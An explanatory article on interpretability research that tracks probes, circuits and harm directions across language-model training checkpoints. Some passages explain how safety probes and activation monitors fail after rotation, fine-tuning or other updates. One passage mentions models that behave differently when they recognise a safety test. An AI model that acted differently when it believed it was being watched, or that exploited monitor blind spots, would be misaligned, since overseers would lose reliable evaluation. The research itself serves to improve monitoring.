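# Tracking a behavior's internal representation across training checkpoints

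## What does it mean to follow a behavior through training?

A large language model starts as a network of random numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network predicts text well, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, during the process. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so anyone who has the file can run it on a sentence and record what it computes. Researchers apply the same measurements to checkpoints from one training run to learn whether a behavior that looks the same from outside still comes from the same internal computations. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the area of AI research that explains a network's outputs by its internal computations.

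### What a transformer computes

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

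Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at this and earlier positions, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the values, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

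The other component of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Write x for the stream that enters a layer, A for its attention heads taken together and M for its MLP. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream that comes out of a standard layer is

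x + A(x) + M(x + A(x)).

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score for each possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. The model pythia-1b, for example, has 16 layers and a stream 2,048 numbers wide. Each layer has 8 heads and 8,192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

Subject-verb agreement in English is one example. After "The key to the cabinet" the verb should be "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should be "are". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, count a model as correct only if it prefers the right verb in both sentences of such a pair. They need this strict test because early in training their models prefer the singular verb whatever the subject is, so scoring each sentence separately would mark them correct half the time.

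Any mechanism that produces correct subject-verb agreement must register the subject's number, carry it to the position just before the verb, and raise the probability of the matching verb form. In a transformer processing "The keys to the cabinet", neurons at "keys" can write "plural" into the residual stream, an attention head can copy it to "cabinet", and later neurons can use it to raise the probability of "are". The heads and neurons that together carry out a behavior form its circuit.

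### The public checkpoint series

Outside the big laboratories, this research depends on developers who publish their intermediate checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained a series of models for this purpose. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all were trained on the Pile, a collection of English text, with the same data in the same order. Each training step processes a batch of about 2.1 million tokens and then adjusts the weights once, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. The team saved each model before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

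The public checkpoints are closely spaced early in training, but not always closely enough. In ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, Yao and colleagues measured agreement accuracy below 2 percent at step 512 and a median of about 97 percent at step 2,000. Only one checkpoint, at step 1,000, lies between those steps, so the public record reveals little about the order in which the parts of the circuit first formed.

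Nine of those ten runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which examined which features of training recur across runs and which are accidents of a single run. *PolyPythias* repeated the training nine more times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each repeat has a new random seed, which changes both the initial weights and the makeup of the batches. Most runs developed alike, but two at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss (the prediction error that training reduces) and ended up as outliers on the benchmarks. A researcher who studied only one of those two could have mistaken its unusual development for the norm.

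Pythia models undergo pretraining and nothing else. Two series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute, go further. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published checkpoints, data and code for a longer sequence of stages:

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the web.
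- Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, better selected mixture with more mathematics and other material the model is weak on.
- Long-context extension, which Olmo 3 has and OLMo 2 lacks, adds long documents so that the model can handle up to 65,000 tokens at once.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model's probabilities toward the preferred kind.
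- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model produce its own answers and strengthens whatever led to those that pass an automatic check.

| Series | Sizes (weights) | Base training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Pretraining, 300 billion tokens | None |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Pretraining and midtraining, 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens in all | Fine-tuning, preference optimization, reinforcement learning |
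| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Pretraining up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining 100 billion, long-context extension 50 or 100 billion | The same three; one variant goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning |

The newer series also have complications. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining three times on differently ordered data and averaged the three sets of weights, so the finished base model does not lie on any single training path. Ettinger and colleagues describe their Olmo 3 release as complete, but Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found no checkpoints from the earliest phase, when Pythia models begin to pick up word forms.

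The choice of series also affects what researchers can study. Dispositions, or stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, depend heavily on post-training, which the Pythia models did not undergo. Most checkpoint studies so far concern grammar, recall of earlier text, and code. There is much less evidence about dispositions, and refusal may not develop the way verb agreement does.

### Behavior, information and implementation

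A model's behavior, information and implementation can all change between checkpoints, but not necessarily together. The behavior is what the model outputs for a given input, here "is" or "are". The information is what its activations represent, such as whether the subject is plural. The implementation is the parts of the model that produce the behavior and the computation they carry out.

Suppose an outside classifier can tell from the activations at "keys" that the subject is plural. The model may still fail the test because no attention head carries that information to the verb's position. Or it may pass by relying on some other trace of the plural elsewhere in the network. So decodability (how well a classifier can read a property from activations) differs from causal use (how much the model's output depends on it).

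A behavior and its implementation also don't always change together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a stable capability does not imply a stable implementation. The parts behind a capability can change places while test scores stay the same. A mechanism can also grow gradually for a long time before test scores jump.

### Kept, rotated, relocated, replaced

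Say that two checkpoints both pass the agreement test. Four things may have happened to the implementation in between.

The mechanism may have been **kept**. In that case, the same neurons write "plural" at "keys", in the same direction of the residual stream, and the same head carries it to the verb.

The representation may have been **rotated**, so that the same components compute the same things in new coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream can rotate without affecting behavior, provided that every matrix touching it rotates too. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ its inverse. If each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW, and each matrix V that reads from it becomes VRᵀ, then the stream x becomes Rx, and a component that reads it gets VRᵀRx = Vx. Every neuron and head receives the same input as before, so the model's output is the same for every text.

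In a stream with only two numbers, (1, 0) might stand for a plural subject. After a quarter turn, the plural is (0, 1). The model's behavior does not change, but a classifier that still reads the first number gets zero.

Exact rotation is an idealization, because some coordinates of the stream have special significance in trained models, though in theory none do. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, researchers at Anthropic tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, because it scales its adjustments separately for each dimension. So training probably does not rotate the coordinates arbitrarily. Still, Barez and colleagues treat mismatched coordinates as a basic technical obstacle to following anything across checkpoints.

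The implementation may have been **relocated**, meaning that other components now carry out the same algorithm. For example, a different head may now carry the subject's number to the verb. In pythia-1b, one head gradually took over from two others after the model had already mastered agreement. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes such handovers in a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives a drink. Individual heads lost their roles to others, while the steps of the computation stayed the same.

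Finally, the algorithm behind the behavior may have been **replaced** by a different one. For example, an early checkpoint might match the verb to the nearest noun, while a later one matches it to the subject. Both would correctly predict "is" after "The key to the cabinet", since "key" and "cabinet" are both singular. Telling them apart takes a phrase whose nouns differ in number, such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest-noun rule wrongly predicts "is".

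The agreement example of replacement is invented, but a real one occurs in small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). Barez and colleagues summarize this case, known as grokking, in their survey. Such a network soon answers all its training sums correctly but does little better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. By then, a general method based on trigonometric identities has been growing alongside the memorized answers, and it eventually replaces them. The network answers the training sums correctly both before and after, so testing it on those alone would not reveal the change. They also caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from these small networks carry over to the pretraining of large language models.

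Real checkpoints can mix the four cases. For example, part of a head's function may move to other components while the whole residual stream drifts into new coordinates. Whether an algorithm counts as relocated or replaced also depends on how finely one describes it. If the whole description is "register the number, carry it, pick the verb", then every working agreement circuit runs the same algorithm and replacement can never occur. A coarser description therefore makes the claim that an algorithm survived less informative.

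### Why outputs alone cannot settle it

A behavioral test compares outputs, so it cannot detect an exact rotation of the internal representation, which leaves the outputs identical for every possible text. If the implementation has been relocated or replaced, the outputs may differ on some inputs, but a finite test can easily miss those differences.

If training kept the implementation, what researchers learned about it at an earlier checkpoint still holds. If it rotated, the model is as trustworthy as before, but a monitor that reads a fixed direction in the residual stream may fail without warning. If it relocated, switching off the old head no longer switches off the behavior.

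Replacement is the most worrying of the four because the new algorithm may act differently on inputs that nobody tried. The choice of test inputs therefore matters a great deal. Yao and colleagues report that the agreement mistakes pythia-1b still makes at the end of training come from sentences where the other noun differs in number from the subject, so a test without such sentences would have missed them all.

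The stakes are higher for dispositions. Two checkpoints might refuse the same list of harmful requests, one because the requests are harmful and the other because they look like a safety test. Their answers would differ only in real use. Barez and colleagues cite models' recognition of tests as a reason not to rely on behavioral evaluation alone. They add that once developers train a model further, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot.

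Test designers also cannot anticipate every behavior that training will change. Ai2 (2026) recounts how Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the effects of preference training on Olmo. The training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, which researchers knew to check. It also made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which nobody had thought to check. Both are changes in behavior, and finding out whether the mechanism behind refusal was rotated, relocated or replaced requires measurements inside the model.

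### The instruments

Researchers use several kinds of tools to measure this. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property such as "plural subject" from activations. Researchers either train it once and apply it unchanged to other checkpoints, or retrain it at each one. A steering direction is a vector added to the activations to push behavior one way or the other. Ablation removes or neutralizes part of the activations to show what the output depends on. Researchers can also use it to trace a circuit and see which of its parts change during training.

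Alignment maps relate the coordinate systems of different checkpoints. A Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection that brings one checkpoint's activations closest to another's. Model stitching feeds the output of one model's lower layers into another model's upper layers to test whether the combination still works.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single features correspond to recognizable concepts. A crosscoder does the same for several checkpoints at once, using one shared dictionary. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values, not how the model represents individual behaviors. Researchers use it to divide a training run into stages.

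## What does probe accuracy show from one checkpoint to the next?

To build a probe for subject number, researchers collect sentences with singular and plural subjects, run them through the model and save the activations at one layer. Each layer produces one activation per token, so they have to choose between using the last token's activation and averaging them all. They then train the probe on the activations from some of the sentences and test it on the rest.

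### How a probe is built

Write h for an activation and y for its label: 1 for plural, 0 for singular. A logistic regression probe has a weight for each number in h, collected in a list w, and a constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and b to get the score w·h + b, and converts the score to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average over the training examples of

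−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is small when p is close to 1 for plural sentences and close to 0 for singular ones. Most researchers add a penalty for large weights, so that the probe does not fit accidents of the training set. The probe predicts "plural" whenever the score is above zero.

The difference of class means needs no such fitting. Researchers average the activations of the plural sentences, do the same for the singular ones, and subtract:

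w = μ(plural) − μ(singular).

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0), and the score w·h depends only on the first number in h. w is a direction in activation space, which researchers can also use for steering.

AUROC is another common measure, and unlike accuracy it doesn't require a cutoff between the two classes. It is the probability that the probe scores a random plural sentence higher than a random singular one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

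### How to read the curve

Researchers usually refit the probe at each checkpoint and plot its score on held-out examples against the training step. The curve typically starts near chance, rises past some threshold (the onset), and then levels off.

The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint can plateau even while training changes how the model represents or computes the information. If the residual stream rotates, the refitted probe's weights can rotate with it, leaving every score the same, whereas a probe carried over unchanged could fail. The refitted probe's accuracy also stays flat if a different attention head starts writing the information, as long as it still reaches the probed layer.

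Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained four probes on 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. Each probe distinguishes between the two sentences in a pair, and its onset is the first checkpoint where its average accuracy across the model's 16 layers reaches 0.70. The word-only score in the table comes from a classifier that uses the words in a sentence and no language model.

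| Probe | Example of the difference within a pair | Word-only score | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | correct or scrambled word order | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

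The onsets in the table come in exactly the order of the word-only scores, so they don't establish that the model learns moral words first and grammar last. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that timing alone cannot separate what the model has learned from how well the words alone predict the label. The onsets are also imprecise. For moral context, the onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split into training and test sets, and the other three curves come from a single split each.

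The evidence that the model represents moral context is stronger. The pairs for that probe come in four kinds, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth. On the finished model, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.85, against 0.60 for a word-only classifier. In the same test, accuracy was 0.55 with random weights and about 0.82 by step 9,000, and it hardly changed after that.

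### When accuracy stops moving

The moral-word probe reaches about 95 percent accuracy by step 4,000 and stays there. Step 4,000 is about 8 billion tokens into a run of more than 2 trillion, so accuracy is flat for almost all of training. It levels off because it measures only the share of examples on the correct side of the probe's boundary, and the two groups can move further apart without changing that share.

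Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much noise a probe can withstand. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the test activations, raising σ in steps from 0.1 to 100. The critical noise is the smallest σ at which accuracy drops below 0.6, and a layer with low critical noise counts as fragile.

Suppose every test example lies on the correct side of the boundary at distance m. Noise moves each one toward or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so the share that stays on the correct side is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share falls to 0.6 when σ is about four times m. In this case, critical noise therefore measures distance from the boundary, which depends on the scale of the activations. If training only doubled every activation, critical noise would double too, although the model would represent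 exactly the same information.

Something similar happened in OLMo 2, where critical noise averaged over layers fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed flat. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to the same typical size and retrained the probes, critical noise barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The rescaled results give little support to the paper's claim that fragility can recover what accuracy misses during pretraining.

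In a fine-tuning experiment, fragility differed between models with nearly the same probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson trained the step-1,000 checkpoint further on fables, on Darwin, or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 for all three. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two kinds of ordinary text. The effect is small and comes from one model per text, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

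The paper also describes three checks on the moral-word probe that Reblitz-Richardson did not run: holding out every pair that contains a given word, testing on paraphrases, and breaking the link between the label and surface features such as sentence length. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer test on moral context makes the first and third unnecessary. But that test used a different probe and different sentences, so the moral-word curve, and the critical noise measured on it, may still reflect vocabulary more than morality.

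### When the words give the answer away

Vocabulary caused more obvious trouble in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, in which Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi followed harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, from random weights to the finished chat model. They posted this exploratory report on LessWrong, an online forum, as a starting point for further work.

The harmful prompts came from one public dataset and covered seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from another dataset. The probe for each category and checkpoint was a difference of class means, computed from 1,000 prompts of each kind and tested on about 150 more. Every probe used layer 15, where a general harm direction scored best in the finished model.

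AUROC was already about 0.9 near random initialization, when the model could not have learned anything about harm. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and its layers preserve some of that vector. If "steal" is common in the harmful prompts and "recipe" in the harmless ones, the average activations for the two sets will differ, and the difference will separate new prompts that contain the same words. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a trained model, Llama-3-8B. A probe for ambition reached 87 percent accuracy on the average of a text's token vectors before the first layer, where no information has yet moved between words.

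Pace and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. In some categories, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to 1 even with random weights, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some other cue.

They also tested the directions on harmful prompts from other datasets. When they paired these with unrelated harmless prompts, AUROC was still high at some early checkpoints. When each harmless prompt was instead a copy of a harmful one with only the harmful content replaced, the random network scored near chance and AUROC rose through training, as one would expect for something the model learns. But the high early scores returned when the harmless copies were also reworded. Rewording only one class can create a new shortcut, because sentence structure then differs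 between the classes.

### Harm directions across training stages

The same report compares the harm directions of different checkpoints by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The checkpoints formed three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the finished base model, and post-training. Similarity was high within each group and lower between groups. The direction changed most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning.

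The uneven spacing of the checkpoints makes the blocks harder to interpret. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at the start of pretraining, then 10,000, then 100,000, and there are none in the last half a million or so steps between step 900,000 and the end of pretraining. A large turn between neighboring checkpoints may only reflect how much training happened between them. Pace and colleagues respond that some block boundaries fall within evenly spaced stretches. They can't say this of the turn at fine-tuning because they don't know how many steps it covers.

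The directions for all seven categories changed at nearly the same times, and the average activation of the harmless prompts shifted with them. This is better evidence of a change in the whole activation space, perhaps partly a rotation, than of a new representation of harm. Cosine similarity alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

Pace and colleagues also tried to steer the finished model with directions from six checkpoints. They added αv to the residual stream, where v is the harm direction and α ranges from −2 to 2, and had another language model judge whether the model refused. Without steering, it refused about 31 percent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made its output incoherent and did not control refusal reliably, even after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onward produced modest, predictable changes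 at small values of α, and those from post-training had much stronger effects. Steering toward harm could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100 percent, while steering away from it lowered the rate only a little.

That is consistent with a model in which representing a request as harmful leads to refusal, but other things can cause refusal too. The failure of the early directions is harder to interpret, because the early model may have had no usable representation of harm, or may have had one in coordinates that later training changed. The steering test also lacks a comparison with random directions of the same length.

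### A probe curve that does not saturate

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, removed most word cues by building datasets from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or in the United States Marine Corps (false). The false answer is true of someone else in the data, so the phrase alone is a weak cue to the label. By contrast, a word-only classifier reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 publicly available safety datasets.

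They measure probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. On true and false statements, error kept falling through most of Olmo 3's training. These figures are for probes trained on a million labels:

| Checkpoint | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (step 10,000 or 15,000) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | not tested |
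| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Nearly all of the post-training gain was in place after supervised fine-tuning. The gain was much larger with fewer probe training labels. With 1,000 labels, the smaller model's probe error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. The size of a change between checkpoints therefore depends on the number of labels, so that number has to stay the same across checkpoints.

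Their main result is a formula for this dependence, fitted to 20 base models from five families. For a model with N billion weights and a probe with D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), where E(N) = A·N^(−α).

E(N) is the floor that the error approaches as the number of labels grows. The constants A, α and B differ between model families and tasks. For a probe that reads every layer of the Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with a million. Wu and Wei suggest that a similar law might include the length of training, but they have not fitted one.

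The Olmo 3 curves cover only this task and a probe on the last token. Part of the fall probably comes from the model learning more facts rather than representing truth more clearly, because a model that never learned where Darnell served has no basis for telling the two statements apart.

### Information the model does not yet act on

A probe can sometimes read an answer from a model's activations before the model can produce it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, including sorting, addition and reversing a list of digits. At the last checkpoint before a model reached a steady 50 percent accuracy on a task, a refitted probe on its final layer picked the correct next token 70 to 99 percent of the time. One model got no five-digit reversals right, while the probe got 70 percent of the tokens right.

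Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The model has to get all five digits right, while the probe gets credit for each correct digit. If errors were independent, 70 percent accuracy per digit would make 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, of full answers correct. Billa also warns that probes can score high with random weights on tasks that have few possible answers.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested a probe and the model on the same nine-way choice. They gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 nine numbered sentences and, at layer 0, added a vector to the activations of one sentence. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. They then asked the model which sentence had changed. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe at layer 24 identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model did so 11.1 percent of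 the time, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

This is a clear case of information that a classifier can read well before the model reports it, but it is artificial because the researchers put the information there. They also chose the setting after looking at results from many, and the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's depends on that choice. When they added the vector at layer 6 instead, the released model answered correctly only 37.7 percent of the time, against 83.1 percent for the probe. The model's later success also doesn't show that it uses the activations the probe reads. Ablation tests can address that question.

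### Controls for a probe curve

The baseline for a probe's accuracy curve is its score on the randomly initialized model at step 0, which is often well above chance. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, it was 37.2 percent, because even random attention heads carry a trace of the added vector to later positions.

As a control, researchers shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still beats chance, something has leaked from the training set to the test set. Rubin and colleagues got 11.3 percent with shuffled labels at step 0, which is about chance. But this control does not detect vocabulary shortcuts. In *What are They Thinking?*, probes trained on random labels fell to about 50 percent, even though averaged word vectors alone reached 87 percent with the real labels. A stricter control gives each word a random label and trains a probe to predict it. If the probe does as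 well on this task as on the real one, it may only be recognizing words. Wu and Wei describe this method but did not use it.

One shuffle is not enough, either. Pace and colleagues ran 20 and got an average AUROC of 0.51, but individual runs scored far from 0.5 at late checkpoints. A random split is never perfectly balanced, so the resulting direction tilts slightly toward or away from harm. Once training has clearly separated the two groups, a slight tilt can produce a very high or very low score.

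**Reworded and out-of-distribution tests** need to change both classes in the same way. Holding out whole types of example also helps. Wu and Wei tested their truth probes on relations that were not in the training set, such as who is married to whom or a film's original language.

Picking the best layer anew at each checkpoint inflates the probe's score and can make a representation seem to move between layers when it hasn't. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the best layer for moral words was 19 midway through pretraining and 10 by the end. But many layers were close to perfect by then, so which one scored highest was largely chance. Averaging over all layers avoids the problem, as does choosing the layer on separate data. At every checkpoint, Pace and colleagues used the layer that worked best in the finished model. This favors late checkpoints, because an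 earlier one may hold the same information in a different layer.

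## Why does a probe trained at one checkpoint fail at a later one?

Because a refitted probe can stay accurate while the representation changes, researchers also use a frozen probe, which they train at one checkpoint and apply unchanged to later ones. Testing both on the same held-out examples usually gives one of four results:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
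| Holds | Holds | The information is still there, mostly along the old direction |
| Falls | Holds | The information is still there, but the old direction no longer captures it |
| Falls | Falls by as much | A linear probe can read less of the information at this layer |
| Falls further | Falls | The information is harder to read, and the old direction also fits worse |

The last pattern appeared during reinforcement learning on code. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that the score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a frozen probe and to 0.792 with a refitted one.

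### A worked example

Suppose a probe's scores for plural and singular sentences form two bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. Take a random plural score and subtract a random singular one. The difference has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 3 this gives 0.98.

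In a simple model, the activations form two round clouds with the same amount of noise in every direction, and their centers are 3 standard deviations of that noise apart. Training turns the line between the centers by an angle θ. The frozen probe still measures along the old direction, where the centers are now only 3 cos θ apart, so its AUROC is Φ(3 cos θ/√2). This is 0.97 after a turn of 30 degrees, 0.86 after 60 degrees, and 0.5, or chance level, after 90 degrees. The refitted probe measures along the new direction, so its AUROC stays at 0.98.

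### Why the gap does not measure rotation

If a frozen probe's score has fallen to 0.86 but a refitted probe still scores 0.98, at least three different changes could explain both scores, including a 60-degree rotation of the behavior's representation.

In one of them, the neurons that write "plural" lose half their effect, which leaves the centers 1.5 apart along the old direction. Other neurons start writing "plural" in a perpendicular direction, where the centers move 2.6 apart. The total distance is √(1.5² + 2.6²), or about 3, so the clouds end up where a 60-degree turn would have put them, even though half of the original signal was lost and a new one made up for it.

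In the other case, the centers stay put, but training adds something unrelated, such as sentence length, to the old direction, which doubles the noise there. The frozen probe again falls to 0.86. If a second coordinate carries only sentence length, the refitted probe can subtract it and get back to 0.98. The frozen probe therefore fails here without any rotation or loss of information.

A fall in the refitted probe's score is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone, may have moved to another layer, or may have taken a form that a linear probe cannot read.

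For a more informative test, researchers run the same texts through both checkpoints, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones without using labels, and apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map made of a matrix and a shift restored their performance in all nine cases, so the information had survived. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so rotation did not fully describe the change.

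Dingeto also produced a case in which the representation was actually lost. An extra training objective pulled the activations toward a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Even refitted probes then failed, although the model predicted text as well as before.

### Monitors after a model update

Developers who use probes to monitor a deployed model face this problem whenever they update the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two chat models, the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The probes covered four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, contains personal information, or describes a high-stakes situation, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The probes read the prompt's final token at six layers, with five probes per layer, each trained on a different sample.

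Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Duan trained three corrections, for general instructions, safety and removing personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The twelfth update, QLoRA, was a safety correction trained on top of a quantized model. Three quantized versions existed only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe.

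Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop. Quantization caused a large drop in 1.9 percent of cases, LoRA in 43 percent (merged or not) and QLoRA in 54 percent. No probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after quantization, while about 14 percent did after fine-tuning. These percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cases, because all the cases come from 21 updated models and only eight separate fine-tuning runs. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models.

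Duan's explanation is that quantization aims to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. But preserving outputs isn't enough to keep a frozen probe working, since an exact rotation of the residual stream preserves every output and still breaks the probe. Quantization also rounds the existing weights, which keeps the coordinates nearly the same, and this probably matters more.

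The four properties differed widely:

| Property | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

Probes that started out worse had large drops more often. Part of this follows from the formula above, by which a turn of 37 degrees takes a probe from 0.848 to 0.794, which counts as a large drop, but takes one at 0.993 only to 0.975, a change too small to count. But the personal-information probes also lost more of their signal. Converting the median changes into distances between the classes gives a loss of roughly 30 percent for personal information and 8 percent for refusal-compliance.

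Training on a behavior does not always degrade the probe for that behavior the most. Privacy training degraded the personal-information probes most, but safety training left the refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable.

The name "refusal-compliance" overstates what these probes measure, however, because their labels describe the prompt and not whether the model refused it. The labels come from XSTest, which contrasts harmless prompts that sound alarming ("How can I kill a Python process?") with similarly worded unsafe ones. The stable probes therefore show that the models still separated these prompts along much the same direction, but not whether safety training changed how they refuse. The harmfulness probes, which also measure a property of the prompt, degraded mainly under the safety updates.

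Refitting the probe recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan checked. Duan then tried to repair probes without labels, using maps between old and new activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC, but the actual results were much better. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

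This is good evidence that the updated activations still contain the information the old probe detected, but it doesn't establish that the same neurons and heads still produce it.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before testing the updated model. For kinds of update missing from its training data, its predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. These predictions could help a developer decide which probes to recheck first.

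### When the direction turns and the probe still works

Heavier training than Duan's does not always break a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on examples curated with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

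Much of this is because the distance between the classes scales with the cosine of the angle, so even a 35-degree turn preserves 82 percent of it. The successors also separated the classes slightly better than the base models, which offset some of the loss. The size of the turn had no clear relation to the change in AUROC, so the angle between two directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe. The turn was also not specific to safety. In the reasoning models, directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts.

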